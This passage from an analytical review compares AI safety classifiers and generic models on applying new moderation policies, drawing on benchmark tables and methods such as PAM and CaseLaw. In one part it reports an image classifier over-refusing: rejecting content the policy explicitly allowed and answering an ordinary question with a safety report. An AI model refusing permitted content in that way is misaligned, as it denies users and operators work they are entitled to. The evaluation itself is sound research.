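Liu and colleagues write that the classifiers "consistently underperform" their generic partners on unseen policies. This holds for Do-Not-Answer, where the generic model scores higher in every pair. But for naming categories on FinancialRisk, their table shows the classifier ahead in four pairs out of five. Three of those leads are only three points, while ShieldGemma-2B scores 0.44 against its partner's 0.19.

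The paper's text also disagrees with its tables in places, and one of these discrepancies changes the conclusion. In the text, Llama-Guard-3-8B's category F1 falls from 0.47 on Aegis to 0.38 on FinancialRisk, but in the table it rises slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. ShieldGemma-9B's score barely changes, from 0.63 to 0.62. A classifier that ignored the policy would be unlikely to produce these table figures. Nothing in Google's training categories corresponds to confidential disclosure or financial impartiality, so ShieldGemma must be using the definitions to some extent to pick the right category this often. It can still miss many violations, as its recall shows.

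Granite Guardian is much better evidence for the view, although it has the highest binary score of the five classifiers on FinancialRisk. On AILuminate, its category precision is 0.08 and its recall is 0.84. If each prompt has one correct category, the model must be naming ten or eleven of the fourteen categories on average. It receives one definition at a time and, once a message looks harmful, answers yes to most of them. Calvi and colleagues tried to train this error out of Shieldstral with questions about neighbouring categories. Granite Guardian's results also show that a good binary score is weak evidence that a classifier reads the policy.

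### What ordinary fine-tuning did

Meta, Google and IBM each trained on different data, so comparing their finished classifiers leaves the cause uncertain. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two generic models on 24,096 Aegis prompts under a single fixed policy. The scores are F1 before and after this training.

| Model | Aegis, binary | FinancialRisk, binary | Aegis, category | FinancialRisk, category |
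|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.72 → 0.87 | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.17 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.01 |

The last column is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can do harm. After fine-tuning, with nothing else changed, each model was far better at naming Aegis categories but almost completely unable to name financial ones.

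But 0.02 is lower than the trained models would score by guessing, since picking one of eight categories at random would score about 0.12. The models answer with codes such as S3 or S8, and they had probably memorised what the codes meant in Aegis. On Do-Not-Answer, the fine-tuned Llama scores 76% on illegal activities and no more than 4% on any other category. Illegal activities have the code S3 there, and S3 in Aegis is criminal planning. The model scores zero on hate speech, which is also an Aegis category but has the code S8 in Aegis and S7 in Do-Not-Answer.

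The model used the old codes even though the prompt listed the correct ones, which is the most literal case of a classifier staying tied to its training policy. The fault is avoidable: Inan and colleagues prevented it by shuffling the category numbers when they trained the first Llama Guard, and ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian answer yes or no, so they have no codes to memorise. The drop to 0.02 therefore shows the effect of careless fine-tuning, and can't explain why those three developers' classifiers missed financial violations.

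The binary scores don't depend on codes, and they show a less dramatic change. Gemma's F1 on FinancialRisk fell by six points as its recall dropped from 0.72 to 0.61. Llama's rose by 17 points because it had flagged nearly everything before training and then learned to discriminate. Doubling the Aegis data by repeating it lowered Llama's F1 from 0.71 to 0.67, so more training on the same policy made it slightly worse at the new one. Gemma is the more relevant case for an operator because it could do the financial task before training. Its six-point loss is real, but much smaller than the 16-point gap between ShieldGemma-2B and its generic partner.

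Other experiments suggest the damage depends on what the training covers. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes two compact classifiers trained for moderation with a fixed list of labels. On Banking77, which tests whether a model can recognise what a bank customer wants, they reach accuracies of 0.08 and 0.01. Omni, a variant with broader abilities, reaches 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the general model it is based on. Banking77 isn't a safety test, but the result fits the idea that narrow training causes a model to lose its ability to use new labels.

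*FinGuard* (2026) reports fine-tuning in the opposite direction. Training the generic Qwen3-8B on financial compliance slightly raised its average F1 on eight general safety benchmarks, from 79.18 to 81.00 for user queries. So specialising a model needn't weaken it on other harms, at least those the generic model already recognised fairly well.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) is consistent with this view, although it first looks like a stronger objection. Its classifier still recognised most unsafe prompts on topics that the researchers had removed from training. The one notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy was 62.2%. A classifier with a broad but fixed idea of harm would catch new topics that are harmful in the usual way. It would be less accurate on copyright, and less accurate still on a question about buying SPY, where only the policy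 makes the message a violation.

### Which policies the classifiers had trained on

Liu and colleagues treat the MLCommons taxonomy as the one the classifiers were trained on. This is right for Llama Guard 3, which, according to Gehrmann and colleagues, adopted that taxonomy. But Google trained ShieldGemma on its own six harm types, and Padhi and colleagues developed Granite Guardian from IBM's separate AI Risk Atlas.

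Aegis isn't quite the MLCommons taxonomy either. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) drew on several lists, including those of OpenAI, Perspective API and Llama Guard, and it has categories for profanity and threats that AILuminate lacks. Only the two Llama Guard models on AILuminate give a clean test of a seen policy, and they caught fewer violations than their partners there too (66% against 99% for the small pair, 64% against 83% for the large one). AILuminate contains no safe prompts, so a model can score well by flagging everything, but the result still suggests that part of Llama Guard 3's low recall isn't caused by unfamiliar rules.

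Ghosh and colleagues list the Do-Not-Answer test among the sources of the Aegis prompts, so the two models fine-tuned on Aegis may have trained on some of its requests. Their recall on Do-Not-Answer still fell, from 0.95 to 0.62 for Llama and from 0.74 to 0.64 for Gemma.

These points weaken the explanation for the FinancialRisk result, but not the paired comparison itself, since the dataset's central rules are unfamiliar to all five classifiers. For the ShieldGemma and Granite pairs, the evidence that specialised training made the models worse at financial rules is stronger than the evidence that they overfitted to the MLCommons taxonomy, which they had not been trained on in that form.

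### Classifiers released since 2024

The five classifiers date from 2024, and developers have since changed both the models and the training. IBM's Granite Guardian, for instance, is now at version 4.1, which *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) cites as an example of checking a text against a stated requirement. We can't infer precisely from the 2024 scores how such models would perform.

The general pattern also holds for later classifiers, however. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral did worse than their generic counterparts in the Bluesky test, and DynaGuard usually gave the same verdict after Li and colleagues deleted the violated rule. In *AfriGuard* (2026), generic models outperform specialised classifiers on African languages, although there the language is unfamiliar rather than the policy.

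*SafePro* (2026) tests classifiers on unsafe instructions to AI agents that do professional work in fields such as property, manufacturing and finance. Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% of them on average, while gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5%. On general safety queries, however, Qwen3Guard's strict setting scores 86.78 in *FinGuard*'s comparison, well above the 79.18 of the generic Qwen3-8B. Its ability to detect standard harms evidently didn't carry over to professional ones, but without plain Qwen3's score on the same instructions, it is unclear whether specialisation made detection worse or the task was simply hard.

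The main counterexample is gpt-oss-safeguard, which beat the generic gpt-oss models on OpenAI's internal test, though the test may have used policies it was trained on. Liu and colleagues themselves think the problem can be fixed, and propose varying the policy text during training. The view is therefore much more convincing for classifiers trained on one taxonomy than for those trained on many.

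A decisive replication would compare gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss, and Qwen3Guard with Qwen3, on a familiar policy and on one that an outside group wrote after the models' release. The researchers would give both models in each pair the same prompt, include many harmless messages, and report scores as well as verdicts, so that a badly placed threshold wouldn't be mistaken for a failure to understand the policy. If gpt-oss-safeguard kept its lead over gpt-oss on the new policy, the view would be wrong about that kind of training. If the lead shrank or reversed, OpenAI's results would seem more likely to reflect familiarity with its rules.

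## The view that a new policy needs labelled examples

A classifier that keeps its lead on an unfamiliar policy may still not be the best tool for enforcing it. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It gives no figures, but the concession has some credibility because it counts against its own product. The company adds that operators may prefer to train such a classifier for more complex risks. Some researchers go further and want every new policy to come with examples, which a model can train on or consult as precedents.

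### What a written rule leaves open

Suppose a children's service tells its chatbot to avoid "complex, sensitive, or adult topics", and a child asks why her grandmother's hair fell out. An answer that gently explains chemotherapy breaks the rule if cancer counts as a sensitive topic. Even a careful reading of the rule won't tell a model whether it does, so someone at the service has to decide. A labelled example records that decision. A longer policy could too, but only if its author had thought of the case.

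People given the same rule do disagree. For *PAM*, a paper on training moderation filters, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to score about a thousand chatbot replies under this rule, from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance). Although the experts shared a detailed scoring guide, each one's score differed from the mean of the other two by an average of 1.06 points.

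Majumdar and colleagues found something similar in the hardest cases, where two general-purpose models reached different verdicts under Bluesky's policy. Two of the researchers independently judged which verdict was better, and their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers labelled all 4,000 posts, their agreement was 0.81, so the policy text was clear enough to decide all but a difficult minority of posts.

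Examples can be ambiguous too. If the service allows the chemotherapy answer, the label alone doesn't show whether cancer is always an acceptable topic or only when a child asks about a relative. A rule can state which feature matters. The case for adding examples to a policy is therefore stronger than the case for replacing the policy with them.

### Turning a policy into training data

Labelling tens of thousands of examples by hand is slow, so Fatehkia and colleagues' method, Policy-Aligned Moderation (PAM), generates them with language models. It first splits the policy into single rules (17 in the experiments). For each rule, a model writes about 17 sets of instructions for inventing user questions. Some instructions mention the rule, while others approach it indirectly, such as instructions to write about traditional holiday dishes when the rule requires allergen warnings. Several models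 write the questions, and another model rewrites the roughly 2% that are unclear or contain blanks such as "[religion]".

Other models then answer each question, some obeying the rule and some breaking it. Ordinary chatbots often refuse to write answers that break the rule, so uncensored models write those. GPT-4o drafts a five-level scoring guide for each rule. Under the rule against medical advice, an answer that prescribes a dose without a disclaimer scores 1, one that borders on a diagnosis scores 3, and one that gives only general information and strongly urges the user to see a professional scores 5. Three language models score every answer, and the average of their scores becomes its label.

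This produces between 39,000 and 212,000 training examples per rule, half of them Arabic translations. After balancing the number of examples at each score, Fatehkia and colleagues train a two-billion-parameter model with one output per rule. People may review the generated instructions and scoring guides, but nobody has to label the answers. The finished filter does not take the policy as input. Like the oldest classifiers, it has a fixed set of scores and needs retraining when a rule changes.

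Fatehkia and colleagues tested the filter on their PAMBench dataset, which has 400 to 1,300 question-and-answer pairs for each of four rules. DynaBench, an earlier test, spreads 500 examples over many synthetic policies. Human experts scored the PAMBench pairs using guides written separately from the ones used in training. The table gives F1 and the time per query, with an average human score of 3 or below counted as a violation. The policy-conditioned models received the rule in the prompt and reasoned before answering.

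| Model | Under 13 | Vegan diets | Arab cultural norms | Medical advice | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Nemotron 4B (NVIDIA) | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| PAM | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

PAM is clearly ahead on vegan diets and cultural norms, behind gpt-oss-safeguard on content for children, and slightly behind DynaGuard on medical advice. The comparison may put the policy-conditioned models at a disadvantage, because none of the four policies is longer than about sixty words. ROOST and OpenAI recommend several hundred words, with definitions and borderline examples. Testing gpt-oss-safeguard with the scoring guide that PAM's judges used would show how much of PAM's lead comes from training rather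 than from a fuller statement of the rule.

Fatehkia and colleagues claim that PAM is 5 to 100 times faster. The lower figure comes from a comparison with Nemotron with its reasoning switched off, which takes 0.05 seconds but has an F1 of only 0.06 on the vegan rule. With reasoning on, Nemotron is about 30 times slower than PAM. A version of PAM that writes out its reasons also takes 0.05 seconds, so roughly a fivefold gain comes from producing scores without writing text. Most of the remaining speedup comes from using a smaller model.

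PAM is impressively fast, but it is weak evidence that a written policy isn't enough. Its training labels come from three generic models that were given the rule and a guide derived from it, so the labels add little to what those models could already get from the text. On the vegan rule, PAM and the average of the three models are both 0.43 points off the human scores. The average is somewhat closer than PAM on medical advice and somewhat further away on the other two rules. PAM mainly shows that a small, fast filter can learn to apply a written policy about as well as the large models that labelled its training data.

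### Searching past decisions

A second approach stores decided cases and looks up similar ones, much as a court consults precedents. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. An extraction model called NoteCap reduces each post to six to eight suspicious quotations, a short account of its main claim, its topic and subtopic, and its manner of expression. An encoder turns this description into a list of numbers z, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Case i gets a vote only if its similarity to the new post reaches the case's own threshold:

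cos(z, z_i) ≥ τ_i

Cases whose offence is only implied have higher similarity thresholds, so they vote only on posts that closely match them. The post gets the label with the most votes, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator. When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them, without changing the models. They can also look up the cases behind any verdict.

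Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added four exemptions, including one for factual accounts of a single person that don't generalise about a gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives recall averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
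|---|---|---|
| Generic model with the written policy | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| Generic model with retrieved cases, never relabelled | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with retrieved cases) | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The 34-point gap between the written policy and CaseLaw in the first column is the best evidence for this view. The line between low and medium risk depends on tone and implication, which are hard to put into rules. However, precedents don't account for the whole gap, because CaseLaw also relies on NoteCap, which Lu and colleagues trained on 100,000 annotated posts. In a simpler test with only safe and unsafe posts, encoding the raw text without NoteCap lowered recall on unsafe posts from 85.2% to 64.6%. The method is "training-free" only in that a policy change requires no new training.

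The second column shows that relabelling cases works, but not that it works better than retraining. Lu and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the fine-tuned model after the change. If the model kept giving its old verdicts while a fifth of the correct labels changed, its score could fall by about 15 points, and it fell by 11. CaseLaw had the new labels for its library, about 8,000 of them if the changes were spread evenly. A fair comparison would retrain the fine-tuned model on the same labels.

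### Past decisions in the prompt

The simplest way to use examples is to put them in the prompt. Llama Guard gained more from a few examples than from OpenAI's category descriptions, but the experiment on Bluesky posts compared written policy and examples more directly. Gemini 3.5 did equally well with the written policy and with past decisions, but on only about 27 violations. Majumdar and colleagues also tested 1,000 posts that resembled moderated ones but that Bluesky had left alone, and they judged 346 of these to be violations. Neither format has a clear advantage. F1 was 0.83 with the written policy and 0.84 with examples for Gemini, 0.81 and 0.82 for Gemma 4, and 0.79 and 0.76 for GPT-5.6.

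These scores come from the best method of choosing examples, which took the ten most typical posts for each label. Choosing the posts most similar to the one under review worked much worse, because the models then flagged too many posts, especially as rude. That seems to contradict CaseLaw, which depends on similar cases. A likely explanation is that all the similar posts in the prompt were ones Bluesky had moderated, while the ten safe posts came from a separate collection, so the only close matches were violations. CaseLaw's library also includes safe posts, which count in its decisions. If this is right, precedents need to include safe posts that resemble violations as well as the violations themselves.

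Including examples also slowed Gemma from about 49 posts a minute to 10, because each request carried many more images. The cost of GPT-5.6 rose 32-fold.

### Separating description from judgement

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) keeps the policy in the prompt but trains the model that applies it. The task, at Meta, is to detect advertisements whose landing pages don't match what the advertisements promise. One model describes the advertisement and the page in 200 to 400 words each, without judging them. A second model receives only these descriptions and the policy, and gives the verdict. A third model generates altered descriptions, some misleading and others that only look misleading, to give the second model more training examples.

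Training alternates between the judge and the describer. The judge learns from the current descriptions. The describer then writes 16 descriptions of each advertisement, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead the judge to the right verdict. Ahmed and colleagues trained on about 120,000 advertisements, mostly labelled by a larger model, and tested on about 2,000 whose labels experts had corrected. The figures are F1 scores for legitimate and misleading advertisements.

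| Method | Legitimate | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the written policy, untrained | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| Describer and judge, both untrained | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| One model, trained end to end | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Trained judge, untrained describer | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| Full method, three rounds | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Full method, no real misleading examples | 78.2 | 93.6 |

Training barely changed the F1 for misleading advertisements but raised it by 10 to 15 points for legitimate ones. With only the written policy, the model recognised 52% of legitimate advertisements, so it was applying the rule far too strictly. Examples corrected this, although a better prompt might have partly corrected it too. The last row is useful for operators with a new policy, because they often have plenty of acceptable content and no violations. They would still need that content and a model that can invent realistic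 violations from the policy.

Splitting the task in two barely improved accuracy by itself. The split is meant to make policy changes easier, since an operator could retrain the text-only judge without retraining the describer. Retraining a full system for images, video and text typically takes weeks, according to Ahmed and colleagues. But they didn't test a policy change, and their best result depends on training the describer for this policy. A describer trained to look for mismatched offers may leave out details that a policy on, say, health claims would need. Xiaohongshu avoids this problem by freezing NoteCap, which it trained to preserve evidence without reference to one policy's labels.

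### Old labels and wrong labels

Examples go out of date when the rules change. In the second row of the CaseLaw table, a model that kept consulting cases with their old labels lost 11 points. An outdated clause in a policy is easy to find and rewrite, but outdated labels may be scattered through thousands of cases.

Examples also pass on their labellers' mistakes. The labels in the Bluesky experiment came from the platform's own moderation, and Majumdar and colleagues judged about 16% of a sample of its flagged posts to be safe. PAM has the same problem with its automatic judges. When Fatehkia and colleagues trained the medical-advice filter on scores from one judge, Gemma, its average error was 0.75 points. The error was 1.20 with another judge, Command R+, and 0.99 with the average of all three judges, so averaging isn't always the safest choice. An operator would have needed some human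 labels to know which judge to trust.

Adding more data doesn't reliably help either. Using a simpler method of generating examples, Fatehkia and colleagues found that the error on the under-13 rule rose from 0.81 to 0.94 as the data grew from 6,000 examples to 120,000. Lu and colleagues did find that F1 rose steadily with a larger library, from 64.0 at 1,000 cases to 83.8 at 40,000, but only when the library had a balanced mix of labels and few near-duplicates. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3. Violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so a platform has to look for them deliberately to keep its library balanced.

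### When examples are worth the cost

PAM's published figures allow a rough estimate of how many messages the filter must check to save as much computing time as a new rule takes to add. Generating the data for one rule takes about 21 hours on four H100s (a type of NVIDIA data-centre chip), or 84 chip-hours, and training the whole 17-rule filter takes another 44. The filter then saves about 1.16 seconds per message compared with gpt-oss-safeguard. If a chip handles one message at a time, breaking even takes roughly 260,000 to 400,000 messages, depending on how much of the training time the rule needs. Compared with the faster DynaGuard-1.7B, it takes 1.7 to 2.6 million. Real servers process many messages at once, which reduces the chip time per message and raises these numbers.

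A forum with 10,000 posts a day would therefore need to keep its rules unchanged for at least a month before PAM became cheaper than gpt-oss-safeguard. If the rules changed every week, PAM would never become cheaper. For a platform with a million posts a day, PAM would become cheaper within hours, and the main concern would be the two or three days without an updated filter. Fatehkia and colleagues designed PAM on the assumption that policies seldom change.

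CaseLaw suits a platform that changes its rules more often but already has a large archive of decisions and moderators to maintain it. Lu and colleagues don't report how long relabelling took. At a minute per case, 8,000 cases would take one person more than three working weeks, though most policy changes would presumably affect fewer cases. A small operator is unlikely to have the 40,000 cases, let alone the 100,000 annotated posts behind NoteCap.

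An operator with little traffic, or a policy that is new or changes often, can sensibly start by giving a model the written policy and a few borderline examples in the prompt. Once the policy is stable, the operator can use human corrections to the model's decisions to train a faster, dedicated filter, and keep the policy-reading model for difficult cases. OpenAI sometimes runs its own policy-reading model in the background while the user continues, and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe.

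## How far transfer reaches as policies become less familiar

An operator who starts with a written policy relies on the classifier to apply rules that may be unlike anything in its training. The risk of mistakes presumably grows as the rules become more unusual, but studies of this are hard to compare because researchers use "unseen" to mean very different things.

### What researchers call unseen

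Liu and colleagues call a policy unseen if it has categories that the MLCommons taxonomy lacks or gives a familiar category a field-specific meaning. Shieldstral's developers also call their test taxonomy unseen, although most of its top-level classes have a loose counterpart in training. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy-unseen" for tests in which the verdict depends on a policy supplied from outside, even if that policy is an ordinary one.

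Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats, including conversations and logs of software agents using tools. They then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard to treat different versions of the same case alike. Its F1 rose by 60.5 points on PolicyGuardBench and by 18.3 on DynaBench, the two tests they label policy-unseen.

The gain on PolicyGuardBench is so large that the original model must have scored below 40. Most of that gain probably came from learning to read agent logs, which make up the benchmark, because the new model gained almost as much (56.6 points) on ATBench, a test of agent logs that doesn't depend on an outside policy. The DynaBench result is a better guide to how well the model follows policies, though part of that gain may also come from the format.

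The other studies vary the policy more directly. For example, *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that permit some common kinds of abuse and forbid others. The table is ordered roughly from the most familiar policies to the least.

| Test | What was new | What was familiar |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* | Wording and boundaries, plus some unusual prohibitions | Images from nine common harm categories |
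| Do-Not-Answer, in Liu and colleagues | Some harms, such as treating the chatbot as a human | Other harms, such as hate speech |
| FinancialRisk, in Liu and colleagues | The domain and several harms | Defamation and personal data |
| *Poly-Guard* | Up to eight domains, with detailed rules | Some of the harms, such as hate speech |
| Dong and colleagues | Permission for common kinds of abuse | The abuse itself |

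None of these tests changes only the policy's wording. Llama Guard's test on OpenAI's categories came close, and the new policy text barely changed the model's score.

### The same images under five policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* starts from unsafe images in the test set of LlavaGuard, an open classifier for images. The researchers used Google's image editor to make a safe version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the resulting 62 pairs under five policies written by Google's Gemini. No image violates the most permissive policy. The strictest, which the paper describes as a zero-tolerance standard, forbids even a picture of a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it.

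The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generic model that reads images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. These are the results for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Scores are F1, except under policy 1, where they are the percentage of images the model correctly allows.

| Training | Policy 1 (permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
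| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Under policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Under policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The study concludes that current methods lack basic generalisation across policies. Its most dramatic evidence is that the model trained under policy 1 called every image safe. But if the training images resembled the test images, "safe" was always the right answer in training, and the model could have learned to give it without using the policy.

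The other rows show smaller and less consistent effects. Training under the strictest policy lowered the score by seven points, or about eight images, under policy 1 and by one point under policy 2. The study calls these drops severe, but the same training slightly raised the scores under policies 3 and 4. Training under policy 4 caused a larger drop of 12 points under policy 5.

The untrained model's scores also don't track how unfamiliar the policies are. Its F1 was 70 under policy 5, which the study describes as counterintuitive, but only 37 under policy 3, which reflects common social norms. The number of images that violate each policy probably explains much of this difference. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 74 under policy 5, so a score of 70 doesn't show that the model understood that policy's ban on kissing.

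LlavaGuard's own results are more worrying. Its training varied the rules but kept the same nine categories, so an operator can exempt a category or adjust its rules but can't add one. QwenGuard-7B, the Qwen-based version, scores 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own test, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without LlavaGuard's training. Averaged over the five new policies, however, QwenGuard scores 32.8 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 48.7. Every image satisfies policy 1, but QwenGuard allowed only 16% of them.

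In one case, policy 2 explicitly allowed educational displays of firearms, but QwenGuard rejected a revolver in what looked like a museum case. When asked a multiple-choice question about the number of cars in a picture, it responded with a safety report. It scores 12.1 on BLINK, a general test of visual understanding, while the untrained model scores 54.7. QwenGuard therefore probably struggles with new policies because it has become worse at following instructions in general, rather than because it is tied to LlavaGuard's rules in particular.

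### Missed violations by category

Liu and colleagues report error rates for each category, which are more informative than a single score for an unseen dataset. They averaged the share of missed violations over seven models: four published classifiers, one generic model and two versions of a small Llama model that they fine-tuned. On Do-Not-Answer, the average ranged from 3% for illegal activity to 75% for misleading information. On FinancialRisk, it ranged from 11% for social media headline risk to 57% for financial services impartiality.

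The table gives these averages for selected categories, along with the percentages for Llama-Guard-3-8B and its generic partner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "D" stands for Do-Not-Answer and "F" for FinancialRisk.

| Category | Close MLCommons category | Average missed | Llama Guard 3 | Generic partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading information (D) | None | 75 | 92 | 61 |
| Leaking sensitive information (D) | None | 70 | 87 | 46 |
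| Treating the chatbot as a human (D) | None | 67 | 78 | 46 |
| Hate speech (D) | Hate | 38 | 74 | 9 |
| Adult content (D) | Sexual content | 22 | 71 | 0 |
| Illegal activity (D) | Several types of crime | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Financial services impartiality (F) | None | 57 | 63 | 39 |
| Confidential disclosure (F) | None | 54 | 61 | 30 |
| Counterfactual narrative (F) | None | 50 | 74 | 29 |
| Defamation (F) | Defamation | 33 | 47 | 0 |
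| Inappropriate language (F) | None | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| Personal data (F) | Privacy | 17 | 23 | 13 |
| Social media headline risk (F) | Partial overlap | 11 | 20 | 1 |

The averages fit the idea that classifiers miss more in categories that are further from known harms. In both datasets, the three categories with the most misses are ones that Liu and colleagues consider very different from MLCommons, while the categories with the fewest misses overlap with it. Training on crime in general helps a classifier recognise a request for help with a crime, but not a question about whether to buy a share, even when the policy forbids it.

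However, the unfamiliar categories may simply be harder. A request that would spread false information can look like an ordinary question, and the classifiers had to judge the request without seeing a reply. The generic model, which had no specialised training on the MLCommons taxonomy, also missed 61% of these requests and 39% of impartiality violations. This is good evidence that the categories are harder, but not proof, because developers give generic models some safety training, which probably covers crime and hate more thoroughly than financial impartiality.

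Comparing Llama Guard 3 with its generic partner makes the effect of distance easier to isolate, since both models face the same messages. Two of the largest gaps between them are for adult content (71 points) and hate speech (65), which are both in Llama Guard 3's training taxonomy. The gap for impartiality, an unfamiliar category, is only 24 points, though it could have been much larger because the generic model caught 61% of those violations. This pattern suggests that distance is not the main cause of the classifier's extra misses.

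A policy may use a familiar category name but define the category differently. Do-Not-Answer's hate speech category, for example, may include milder requests than those Meta labelled as hate. If so, the policy was new to Llama Guard 3 despite the familiar name, and comparing category names is a poor way to measure how much a policy differs from the one used in training.

A comparison of two one-billion-parameter Llama models gives mixed evidence on whether familiarity with a category helps. Llama-Guard-3-1B, which uses the MLCommons categories, and a model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on Aegis under a fixed policy caught similar shares of FinancialRisk violations overall, 58% and 55%. The Aegis model missed 11% of inappropriate language, while Llama Guard missed 65%. This looks like an effect of familiarity, since only Aegis has a profanity category and the difficulty was the same for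 both models. But Llama Guard had no advantage on defamation, which is a category only in MLCommons. It missed 49%, and the Aegis model missed 43%.

Some categories also produce both missed violations and false alarms. Llama-Guard-3-1B missed 52% of impartiality violations and wrongly flagged 221 messages under the same category. Lowering its threshold would catch more violations but add to the false alarms. Across the seven models, impartiality and financial misconduct account for about four-fifths of all false alarms on FinancialRisk. The models can evidently detect when a message concerns the subject of these rules, but not whether it breaks them.

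### When the domain is new

A new domain can contain familiar kinds of harm. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on MedSafetyBench, a set of 900 harmful requests sorted by principles of medical ethics. The model flagged 68% of them, slightly more than the 64% it flagged on AILuminate, which uses the MLCommons taxonomy. Its F1 for identifying the violated category was lower on MedSafetyBench, at 0.30 compared with 0.48 on AILuminate. Many of the medical requests were probably harmful by ordinary standards, so the model could flag them without identifying which principle they broke.

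*Poly-Guard*, also called GuardSet-X, covers more domains. It extracts over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, then uses language models to write violations and similar harmless texts. Safe and unsafe texts are balanced in number, so F1 is easier to compare across domains than between Aegis and FinancialRisk. The table shows F1 for five of the 19 classifiers tested, with messaging platforms representing social media.

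| Classifier | Messaging | Finance | Law | EU AI Act | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 67.9 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 5.3 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 37.0 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 11.7 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 22.0 | 16.6 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 59.1 |

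The domains' order of difficulty varies by classifier. Granite Guardian does better on finance than on messaging, while ShieldGemma almost completely fails on finance. This suggests that training coverage matters a great deal, and that ShieldGemma's score is unlikely to be due to finance being inherently difficult.

Low scores here don't necessarily mean that a classifier failed to follow a policy. OpenAI's moderation API doesn't accept one, so its scores can only measure how well its built-in categories cover each domain. ShieldGemma scored 1.9, but the same model reached an F1 of 0.70 on FinancialRisk when Liu and colleagues gave it financial definitions. The messages differ, so comparing the two scores doesn't directly measure how much the definitions helped, but the second score shows that ShieldGemma can detect at least some financial violations.

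Performance also varies widely within a domain. On Instagram's rules, the 19 classifiers have an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. An operator can therefore learn little from a classifier's good performance on "social media" as a whole.

Llama Guard's history is another reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything. On Instagram's misinformation rules, its F1 rose from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth. Both versions classified the same texts, so the first version's failure came from the model. But Meta changed both the safety training and the underlying language model between versions, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

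### Permission for familiar abuse

A policy whose categories are all familiar can still be hard to follow if it permits something that developers usually train models to flag. Dong and colleagues tested this by running the *GMP* benchmark on more than 20 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They didn't test specialised classifiers, so the results concern the safety training of general-purpose models.

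In the first of the benchmark's two tasks, a model must name every violation in each of 1,400 posts, using 12 fixed categories. Most of the unsafe posts fall into more than one category. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.79 with all labels pooled, but 0.54 with every category weighted equally. It did much worse on rare categories such as drug abuse, although the policy was the same throughout and these harms are familiar. This is another sign that some categories are difficult for reasons other than an unfamiliar policy.

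The second task uses 2,000 posts and four sets of rules. Each set forbids certain combinations of an offence and a target, such as hate based on religion, and permits everything else. An insult that breaks a shopping site's rules may be allowed in an esports chat. The table gives F1 for three of the models.

| Setting | What the rules forbid | DeepSeek-v3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
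| News livestream | Some kinds of hate, class discrimination, immoral behaviour | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Esports chat | Hate based on religion or sexual orientation, insults about gender, disability discrimination | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Shopping reviews | Insults, immoral behaviour, some kinds of hate | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
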